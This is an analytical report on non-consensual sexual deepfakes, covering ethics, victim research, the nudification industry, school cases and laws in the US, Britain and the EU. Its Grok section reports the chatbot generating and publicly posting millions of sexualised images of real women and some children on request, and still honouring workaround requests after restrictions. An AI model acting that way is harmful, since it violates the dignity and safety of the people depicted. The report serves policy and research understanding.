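Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman from pictures she has posted online, and it is certain that she will never find out and nobody else will ever see it. The philosopher Carl Öhman used this case in 2020 to set out what he called the "pervert's dilemma". He claimed that most people think the man does something wrong, but also think it is normally acceptable to have a sexual fantasy about someone without asking her. Yet both the deepfake and the fantasy are private images based on what she has shown in public, and neither affects her life. Anyone who condemns the deepfake but accepts the fantasy needs to find a relevant difference between them.

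One reply is that a deepfake can get out. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, point out that the maker might share the digital file, on purpose or by accident, or a hacker might steal it. Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* similarly distinguishes fakes from fantasies by their potential to become public. This is a good answer in real cases, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because Öhman's case rules out any leak.

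According to Kirkpatrick, Öhman's solution was to look at the practice as a whole, which he thought inseparable from the degradation of women. That gives society a reason to object to sexual deepfakes, but doesn't explain what a man who makes one has done to the woman it depicts. Kirkpatrick answers that a fantasy comes from the man's imagination and stays there, whereas a deepfake uses data from her face to produce a performance she never gave. He admits that this may not persuade anyone who doesn't already think the private deepfake is wrong, and calls the result an "intuition stalemate". The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whom he cites, think it isn't obvious that someone who keeps such a deepfake to himself does anything inherently wrong.

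The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) accepts that sexual deepfakes may distress the people in them, but suggests that the images can also be understood as sexual fantasy or as part of remix culture. It questions whether criminal law is the best response. The comparison with fantasy is much weaker once the maker publishes the image, since fantasies are harmless largely because other people can't see them.

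Keren-Paz proposes a compromise for civil law. A man who makes a sexual deepfake for his own use would not be liable just for making it, but he would be liable if it leaked, even if the leak was not his fault. Keren-Paz also sees a good case for liability if the woman depicted learns that the image exists. This seems a sensible way to handle the stalemate, because the person who chose to create the risk would be responsible for the resulting harm.

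### Images of children

Laws originally banned sexual photographs of children because making them usually involved abusing a child. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this reason in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), and many organisations now use the term "child sexual abuse material". But the reason doesn't cover a nudified school photograph, because nobody touched the child to make it.

Benn's argument from consent does apply to fake sexual images of real children. Unlike an adult, a child cannot consent to appear in a sexual image, and a parent cannot consent on the child's behalf. Every sexual image of a real child therefore wrongs that child, whether it was made with a camera or with software. US law covers altered images that appear to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct, and British law covers "pseudo-photographs", manipulated images that look like real photographs.

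This argument doesn't apply to a child who doesn't exist. Keren-Paz thinks that bans on drawings and other non-photographic images of fictional children rest at best on a disputed claim that viewing them leads people to commit offences. The case for banning realistic synthetic images is stronger. The image generator may have been trained on photographs of real abuse, and an offender can use its output to groom a child. Police may also search for a child who doesn't exist, or fail to search for a real victim, because they can't tell whether a picture is synthetic.

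### What victims experience

Most of the evidence on victims comes from research on image-based sexual abuse more broadly, mainly from people whose real images someone took or shared. Researchers often assume that these findings also apply to deepfakes. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) summarises interview studies that found post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts among victims. Some victims also became isolated, blamed themselves, lost trust in other people or feared it would happen again. The harm can last because images that have been online might reappear at any time.

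Like a real intimate photograph shared without consent, a deepfake can resurface years later, and acquaintances who see it may not know or care that it is fake. Someone whose former partner shares a real photograph is also betrayed by a person she trusted with it, which isn't the case when a stranger makes a deepfake. But a woman can't protect herself from deepfakes by being careful about whom she trusts with nude photographs, because a deepfake can be made even if she has never taken one.

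Large surveys don't settle how sexual deepfakes affect their victims. Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in 2023. Of those who had experienced image-based sexual abuse, 61.4% reported at least one resulting harm and about a third said it had damaged their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health damage. But the researchers asked each victim about their most significant experience, which might have been secret filming, theft, a threat, sharing or an altered image, and combined the answers, so the results don't show how victims of altered images fared, let alone victims of deepfakes. Deepfake victims are also a small group in surveys of this kind. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) reports that 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims.

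Umbach and colleagues asked people in a survey how the abuse had harmed them. Of the 274 written answers from those who chose "other", 74% reported no impact, sometimes because nobody had shared the images. One Dutch woman was untroubled because the man had kept the footage to himself. The survey didn't list "no impact" as an option, so these answers can't show how common that reaction was. But they are evidence that a person can be wronged, on the consent account, without feeling harmed.

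The best recent evidence on sexual deepfakes specifically comes from *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026), which analysed 134 Reddit posts about specific cases, 43 of them written by victims, and studied seven of the discussions in detail. In one, a student received anonymous messages about fake nude images of herself, and someone then sent the images to people she knew. The maker had used photographs from her public professional account. She described fear and embarrassment, but also sought legal advice, contacted the police and insisted on her right to take part in online life without fear.

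In another discussion, a woman had discovered that her partner was secretly making sexual deepfakes of her. She wrote of shock, betrayal and physical distress, and no longer knew whether to stay with him. In Le and Döring's summary, her distress came from what he had done and hidden from her rather than from other people seeing the images. Some commenters told her that it wasn't really wrong because they were already intimate. A third woman found that her partner had made deepfakes of former girlfriends and acquaintances. She wasn't in them, but she described anger, disgust and a loss of self-worth, and agonised over whether to tell the women he had depicted.

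These accounts show that a sexual deepfake can cause serious distress once someone finds out about it, even if the maker never publishes it. They don't show how often this happens. Le and Döring couldn't verify the posts, and people who are upset are more likely than others to ask strangers for advice. The researchers also chose the seven discussions partly because those discussions had attracted many comments. And a woman who never discovers a deepfake of herself can't post about it, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many private deepfakes stay private.

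There is even less evidence that victims withdraw from public life or lose work. Le and Döring cite earlier research on digitally altered sexual images, which found that women were more likely to suffer severe and lasting harm, including to their careers. The student who found fake nude images of herself was determined to stay online and wrote about it publicly. But a woman who quietly closes her professional profile or decides not to apply for a job may never appear in a study.

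## Who makes sexual deepfakes and whom they depict

The Reddit forum where hobbyists posted the first sexual deepfakes had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it. Many of them moved to MrDeepFakes, a website that combined a video library, a help forum and a marketplace. The download page for one popular face-swapping program sent users there for technical support, according to Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. People who lacked the skill or hardware to make a video could pay a member to make one. The site's rules allowed only videos of celebrities, and most of the people shown were women. At its peak in 2023, it held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The site shut down in May 2025.

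By then, most people who wanted a sexual deepfake no longer needed a skilled hobbyist. An app released in 2019 turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in one step, and had more than 95,000 active users. It didn't work on men, because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. Diffusion models later made the results more convincing. In *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the analysis firm Graphika, Lakatos (2023) described how the trade in these images moved from custom work on niche forums to automated online businesses. In one month, 34 providers had more than 24 million unique visitors.

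The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's report *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 nudification websites, which together averaged 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The trade has probably grown, but the two totals come from lists of different lengths. The combined figure also counts a person once for each site they visit, and many visitors may leave without uploading a picture.

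A typical site gives a new user one to five free pictures, then sells credits or a subscription for about $10 to $20 a month. Some sites charge well under a dollar a picture. More and more sites can also turn one photograph into a short explicit video, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. The sites often market themselves to men. ISD found that their demonstrations mostly show women's bodies, and that some sites offer to undress "ex-girlfriends".

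### The businesses behind the trade

Nudification sites need hosting, a way for customers to sign in, publicity and a way to take money, and they get much of this from ordinary companies. In 2025 Lakatos led a review of 85 sites for Indicator. It found signs in the sites' code that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The code doesn't show whether anyone at these companies knew what the sites did.

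Some sites disguise how they take payment. ISD detected mainstream payment services on dozens of the 181 sites, though it didn't test them all and found no evidence that the payment companies knew. When it followed the payments on 28 sites, it found card checkouts that converted the money into cryptocurrency. These checkouts show customers a familiar card logo, but the card company may not know what they are buying.

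Large platforms also carry advertisements for nudification tools. Indicator found more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms in 2025. Advertising may matter less than that number suggests, however. For the ten most popular sites, ISD attributed under 3% of visits to display advertisements and 25% to unpaid search results. Just over half the visits were direct, which usually means that the visitor typed the address or had saved it. Removing every advertisement would make the sites harder for newcomers to find, but most visitors already know the address.

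People who make images on their own computers rely on model repositories, websites where developers share AI models. Once someone downloads an open image model, its developer can't control how they use it. Users can also add an adapter, a small file that lets the model reproduce a particular person's face. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 deepfake models on these repositories. When one repository banned models of real people in April 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of those models to another.

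Beginners also learn from each other. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan, a largely anonymous discussion site, and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025. The 4chan users mostly exchanged images and technical help, while much of the Reddit material promoted paid tools. The researchers linked 56.3% of cases in which a newcomer started making images to people who taught others. Some of those newcomers would probably have started without that help, since keen beginners are the most likely to look for a teacher.

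The usual estimate of the trade's size, $36 million a year, comes from Indicator's review of 85 sites. WIRED reported in July 2025 that the calculation covered only 18 of them. It combined subscription prices, the traffic that the sites sent to payment providers and an estimate of how many visitors became customers, which gave revenue of $2.6 million to $18.4 million over six months. Doubling that range gives roughly $5 million to $36 million a year, so the usual estimate is the upper end.

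Thred gives the figure as approximately $36 million and Ding and colleagues give it as "over" $36 million, but $36 million is the top of the range for the 18 sites. The whole trade could be larger, because the calculation left out the other 67 sites and sales through the messaging app Telegram.

Ding and colleagues also report a much higher figure, $117 million, for apps in Apple's and Google's stores. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, had found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress someone in a photograph, and users had downloaded them 705 million times. With that many downloads, a large share of the customers presumably wanted an ordinary photo editor, so the $117 million isn't an estimate of what people spend on nudification.

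### Celebrities and private people

Makers now need only one photograph, so private people can be expected to make up a larger share of those depicted. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) looked for this change in 41 days of archived posts, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, on a 4chan board where people request sexual images and others make them.

The researchers' software first picked out sexual images, then looked for signs that AI had generated or altered them. This left 15,902 images, to which the researchers added 8,203 videos, making 24,105 items. An AI model then judged whether each item showed a celebrity, and its answer was checked. Even though the researchers counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work.

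This contrast is weak evidence of change over time. The earlier work covered MrDeepFakes, which banned videos of private people, while the 4chan board has no such rule. This difference in rules could explain most of the gap. To measure a change, researchers would need figures for the 4chan board from several years ago.

The figure of 55.8% is uncertain too. The celebrity classifier was right about 88 of 100 test images. If it was wrong about 12% of all the items, and always in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. It probably missed celebrities more often than it labelled ordinary people as celebrities, because the researchers had added the second check to prevent the latter error, and the model may not recognise an influencer with 12,000 followers.

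Cui and colleagues counted every video as a sexual deepfake because more than 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. A 2% error rate would affect only about 160 videos. A more serious problem is that AI-generated sexual content doesn't always show a real person. If some videos or images showed an invented woman, the classifier would have labeled her a non-celebrity.

The requests are better evidence that users want images of private people, because users often attached a photograph of the person they wanted depicted. Of 16,876 requests, 74.8% were for non-celebrities, although the researchers used the same classifier on many of them. Some makers accepted only requests for people the requester knew in real life, and a few asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. The researchers conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles.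 The data don't fully establish this, since a man can also request an image of a stranger whose photograph he found online. But private people clearly account for a large share of the images on this board, and quite possibly most of them.

Sixty-one users who posted under a name and shared at least five items each produced about a fifth of the total. The most prolific posted 780 items. Production may be even more concentrated, because 91% of posts were anonymous and one person could have made many of them. Some makers gave away images to attract paying customers, and others seemed to enjoy the recognition. Most people who asked for an image didn't get one; the researchers could match only 22.6% of requests to a response.

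### Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and owns X. In December 2025 xAI introduced a feature that let users edit a picture on X by replying to it and telling Grok what to change. Grok's account then posted the new picture in the same conversation.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* divides the older way of making and publishing a sexual deepfake into four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it. On X, a single public request replaced all four. The likely audience also changed, because a woman who had posted a photograph of herself might find the sexualised version directly underneath it, where her followers could see it too.

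Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before his post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after. Users asked for sexualised pictures of children as well as women. ISD found that users often added increasingly vulgar requests to the same thread, and concluded that public humiliation was a common motive.

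X initially put the responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes an early January statement in which the company promised consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. But the users had only asked for the pictures, which xAI's software made and Grok's own account published.

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC News report from April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from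 its app store.

### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That was 65% of the sample, which would mean about 3 million images if the same share applied to the total.

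The sample was large enough that chance could shift the estimate by only about 1%. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters far more, because it included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok had generated from text alone. Some users may also have edited pictures of themselves. The number of sexual deepfakes must therefore be lower than the estimated three million, though nobody knows by how much.

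CCDH also identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because this estimate rests on so few images, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as a minimum. CCDH's category also included pictures of children in swimwear, which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material in every jurisdiction.

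The New York Times separately estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. Its journalists ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The estimate is lower than CCDH's partly because it leaves out men and children and covers two fewer days. Like CCDH's, it doesn't show how many of the women were real, but it suggests that CCDH's figure isn't just a result of the method used.

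Conger and colleagues compare these numbers with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes. An explicit video is usually worse than a still picture of someone in a bikini, so the totals aren't directly comparable as measures of harm. But visitors to MrDeepFakes had to seek out its videos, whereas Grok published its pictures on a mainstream social network.

Governments reacted within days. By 6 January, Britain's technology secretary had demanded urgent action from X and the European Commission had denounced the images, according to Fortune (2026). Several countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X that month and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act two weeks later.

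These investigations have moved much more slowly than the images spread. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its inquiry in October. In December, Vergnolle described the Commission's case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules.

### What Grok produced after the restrictions

People kept asking Grok to sexualise women after X restricted it. ISD counted more than 33,000 posts in February in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, and more than 15,000 in March. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that Grok was still producing the images, although ISD thought it had stopped.

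The researchers asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, and X refused. They then collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had posted an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexual image of a real person and received one. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. The team used only one reviewer to limit how many people had to look at the material.

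In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Without those cases, the share falls to 2.94%.

The 65% and 3% figures for sexualised images are not comparable. CCDH counted any image that met its definition, even if nobody had asked for anything sexual, while the later study counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. No one applied the later study's method to conversations from early January, so the effect of X's restrictions is unknown.

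The 3% figure may also be too low, because the reviewer looked only at conversations that the model had flagged. The researchers tested the model on 200 conversations, half of them flagged and half not, and it missed very few real cases. But the full set had more than 47,000 unflagged conversations. If one in every 100 of those was a real case, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would rise to 4%.

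A few users were responsible for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases involved 839 users, but the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active for about a fifth. Suspending those nine accounts early might have prevented several hundred images. Many requests would have been harder to block with a simple nudity filter. About 60% asked for more revealing clothing, 42% asked Grok to remove clothes or show more of the body, and many conversations involved both.

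The images usually depicted one person, and 80.9% of the people in them appeared to be women or girls. The model's gender labels matched those of human reviewers 99.5% of the time. The model also labelled 25.1% of those depicted as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but its labels for such roles were correct only 52% of the time.

The researchers think they have underestimated the share of private individuals, because the model may have misclassified some of them. It could also have made the opposite mistake, since a minor influencer can look like a private person in a photograph. The study does show that the abuse was spread widely, as the two celebrities the model named most often appeared in only 28 conversations each. Musk was also among the most frequently named.

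### Schools and workplaces

When the maker knows the person in the picture, the two often belong to the same school or workplace. Counting only incidents that became known, Medeiros and colleagues report that students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used AI to make sexual images of classmates since 2023. There were at least 600 victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case.

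South Korea had the largest known wave of sexual deepfakes. In August 2024, journalists and students exposed Telegram groups that shared sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, university students and teachers. Many groups focused on a particular school or university. Police recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes that year and identified 682 suspects, of whom 548 (80%) were teenagers. More than 100 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment. Teenagers may make a smaller share of the country's sexual deepfakes than these figures suggest, because a boy who shares pictures with his classmates is easier to identify than an anonymous adult.

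Adults were behind one of the most serious Korean cases. Two graduates of Seoul National University made and shared sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, including some who had studied there. Victims went to the police, who at first failed to identify the men. An activist, Won Eun-ji, then posed as a man to get into their Telegram groups and helped police catch the main offender. In October 2024 a court sentenced the two men to ten and four years in prison, and an appeal court later reduced both sentences.

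The Korean groups also targeted women at work. Korean media reported that one group required new members to supply photographs of women in the armed forces. The defence ministry responded by hiding staff photographs on its internal network. Ding and colleagues report that some schools in South Korea and Australia have similarly let students remove their pictures from yearbooks. These precautions give makers fewer photographs to use, but potential victims have to become less visible.

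A man who had supervised staff at a university bar in Sydney posted sexual deepfakes of 26 women he knew, several of them former colleagues. He published some women's personal details with the pictures. One of the women and her partner spent more than A$20,000 gathering evidence because they thought the police were doing too little. In 2024 a court sentenced the perpetrator to nine years in prison.

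A case from Louisiana in August 2025 shows that a school can fail a victim even when she reports the images straight away. Fake nude pictures of girls at a middle school were spreading on Snapchat, where messages disappear after people view them. A 13-year-old girl asked the school for help, but staff couldn't find the pictures and the principal doubted they existed. On the bus home she saw a boy showing one to another student, and she hit him. The school expelled her and sent her to an alternative school.

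The sheriff's office later charged two boys under a state law on AI-generated images. By then, investigators had found pictures of eight girls and two adults. The school board let the 13-year-old return to her school that autumn but put her on probation.

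## Laws, shutdowns and removal of sexual deepfakes

The charges in Louisiana came only after the pictures had spread around the school. A law against sexual deepfakes can apply when someone makes the image, when someone shares it, when a website fails to remove it, or when a company supplies the tool. Most governments began with laws against sharing and added the rest later.

| | Making | Sharing | Failing to remove | Supplying the tool |
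|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No specific crime if the image shows an adult | Crime since May 2025 | 48-hour duty since May 2026 | No ban, though some states have one |
| England and Wales | Crime since February 2026 | Crime since January 2024 | 48-hour duty passed in April 2026 | Crime under an Act passed in April 2026 |
| European Union | Left to member states | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | Duty to act on complaints, with no fixed deadline | Ban since 2 December 2026 |

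### Making and sharing

The main US law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent. Prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, including psychological harm. The crime excludes matters of public concern and anything the person depicted voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for a real image, although a convincing fake may frighten the victim just as much.

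The definition leaves gaps. An image must show nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted probably fall outside it. A reasonable person must also be unable to tell the image from a real one. The DEFIANCE bill says that a label makes no difference, but the Take It Down Act has no such clause, so a defendant could argue that a picture stamped "AI-generated" isn't a forgery. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define "publish". A court might decide that sending a picture to one other person doesn't count.

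The first conviction came in April 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, an Ohio man harassed at least six women using real and AI-generated nude images. He sent one woman's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He also made sexual deepfakes of boys from his community.

*First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a court sentenced a man to 15 years in September. The new Act's maximum sentences are low, so most of that term can't be due to it. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The case also shows how long a victim may wait for protection. Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 after a woman reported him, but he kept harassing women until his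 federal arrest that June.

Federal law doesn't specifically forbid making a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeping it private, but the law in England and Wales does. New offences took effect there on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. One covers creating a fake intimate image of an adult and another covers requesting one, as ministers explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The second offence applies to people who ask someone else to make the image, like those on the 4chan request board.

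A man in England who secretly makes sexual deepfakes of his partner can therefore be committing a crime even if nobody else sees them. Parliament has in effect rejected the argument that a private deepfake is no worse than a fantasy. But police will rarely learn of a private deepfake unless the partner finds it.

Some US states, including Texas, also punish people for making sexual deepfakes. It is less certain that the Constitution allows this when the maker doesn't share the image. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possession at home of AI-generated sexual images of children who don't exist. The ruling doesn't settle the question for deepfakes, because they depict real people.

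A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise creating a sexual deepfake and then making it public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The EU has no common rule on creating one without making it public.

### Supplying the tool

Most US states have focused on individual users. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five explicitly applied to technology companies, two of which concerned websites that host the images.

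Tennessee and Arkansas have laws aimed at the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. Tennessee's law covers technology designed to make them, so it can apply to a nudification app before anyone has used it. Arkansas's law lets the attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that someone has used to make a deepfake, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. That makes Arkansas's law better suited to general-purpose tools such as Grok.

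Minnesota went further in May 2026 by prohibiting anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify pictures with it. xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification tools and Grok's conduct but thinks Minnesota's law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Such a ban could apply to an ordinary photo editor that a few customers misuse, but one limited to apps designed for nudification would miss Grok.

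Britain's Crime and Policing Act criminalises making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). Companies can be guilty too, and a tool can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form" (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026). That definition seems wide enough to cover some of the adapter files that hobbyists trade. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October, which suggests that the offence is in force or soon will be.

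The EU's ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. This is a serious threat to a firm like xAI, but less so to an anonymous operator who can move to a new web address. The ban is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

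### Removing images from platforms

Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty applies to sites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual images, but not to email or broadband providers. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. The law firm notes that how hard a platform must look for copies is still uncertain.

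The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing the duty the same day and opened a website for complaints. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. Days later it warned 12 nudification sites that they seemed to have no clear removal process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC sends warning letters to 12 nudify AI websites* (2026). The FTC had to rely on a law about removal because no federal law bans the tools, so a site might comply by adding a working complaints form and still sell fake nudes.

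The removal duty probably covers deepfakes, because the Act defines a "digital forgery" as a kind of "intimate visual depiction". But the Congressional Research Service notes that the criminal part of the Act mentions both terms, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could infer that Congress left fakes out on purpose. Platforms may also argue that they are still protected by Section 230, the law that shields them from many claims over users' posts.

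Britain's new duty has the same 48-hour limit but also covers search engines, which must stop users finding reported images. A person who ignores a formal Ofcom decision about such images can be criminally liable. According to Osborne Clarke, the Online Safety Act still doesn't apply to a chatbot that only talks to its user, doesn't search multiple websites and doesn't generate pornography, though ministers now have the power to extend the law.

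Ofcom also wants platforms to block copies before anyone reports them. Its recommended method, *hash matching*, converts a known image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. Under Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, this recommendation took effect on 30 September 2026. Ofcom says the technique can detect similar versions as well as exact copies. But someone who runs the same photograph through a nudification app again may get an image different enough to avoid a match.

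The best test of whether platforms remove reported content predates these duties. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

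This was a small test on one platform, and a report from a real victim might have been more successful. But the difference is too large to be chance, and it shows X could remove images quickly. Legal risk is the most likely explanation. A US platform that ignores a valid copyright complaint can lose its protection from being sued, whereas ignoring a report of non-consensual nudity had no comparable consequence under federal law until the Take It Down Act, which was not yet law when the test was run in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit since the new duty began, so it isn't known whether X now treats the two kinds of report alike.

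### The objection to fast removal

Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the 48-hour deadline, like the NO FAKES bill, will lead platforms to delete lawful images to be safe. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, and a moderator with hundreds of complaints and two days to answer them will tend to delete when in doubt. Someone could exploit this to remove an adult performer's consensual work or a news photograph that embarrasses a politician.

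The person who posted the image also has little recourse. US copyright law lets an uploader contest a removal and makes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement liable for damages. The Take It Down Act includes neither protection.

Supporters can reply that the two mistakes aren't equally serious. A platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but it can't recall copies of a deepfake that viewers have already saved. For this reason, Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of image-based abuse, asked why Britain had allowed 48 hours rather than 24 or 12, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. The law also covers only intimate images, so it threatens much less speech than a general rule against offensive content would.

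The highest courts of six U.S. states have upheld laws against publishing such images, the Congressional Research Service reports, but most of those laws did not require removal. The reply justifies acting quickly, but not leaving the uploader without an appeal. Congress could add an appeal and a penalty for knowingly false removal requests without making victims wait longer, if the picture stayed down during the dispute.

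### The closure of MrDeepFakes

The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepFakes shut down, blaming lost data and a "critical service provider" that had withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the provider to act.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites, using 48 weeks of posts from November 2024 to September 2025. Website A is a forum with a section for deepfakes. Website B is an image board where users tag uploads with labels such as "AI-generated" or "Fakes". The third site is 4chan, where they studied a board for adult requests. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts on that board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes.

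The researchers used a *synthetic control* to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because a site might have been growing anyway. For each site, they blended the figures from its other pornographic sections, weighted so that the blend followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote. For example, a blend of 60% of one section's posts and 40% of another's might match the deepfake section for six months. If the blend then predicts 1,000 posts for a week in June and the deepfake section gets 1,400, the estimated effect is 400 posts.

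To check whether such a gap could have arisen by chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the vote had affected that section instead. They then ranked the sections by how sharply each departed from its own blend after the vote.

| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
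| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Website A's deepfake section also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than its synthetic control, and Website B's "AI-generated" section gained 11 more than its own. The gaps for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" could easily be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that posting on the three sites did not collapse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that the two events caused the increases, mainly by moving activity from one site to another. That conclusion is plausible, since MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit closed its deepfake forum, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

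The timing on Website A is a problem because posting there began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the US law or reacted to a British Online Safety Act deadline on 16 March. When they used that deadline as the starting date, the gap was about the same, at 763 posts a week. MrDeepFakes closed later, so its closure can hardly explain why the divergence began.

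Better AI tools could explain the early rise. They would increase the number of deepfakes without affecting the sections for ordinary pornography, so the synthetic control would not account for their effect. Users displaced from MrDeepFakes also probably can't explain the whole increase. That site had about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week, although the two sites' posts aren't directly comparable.

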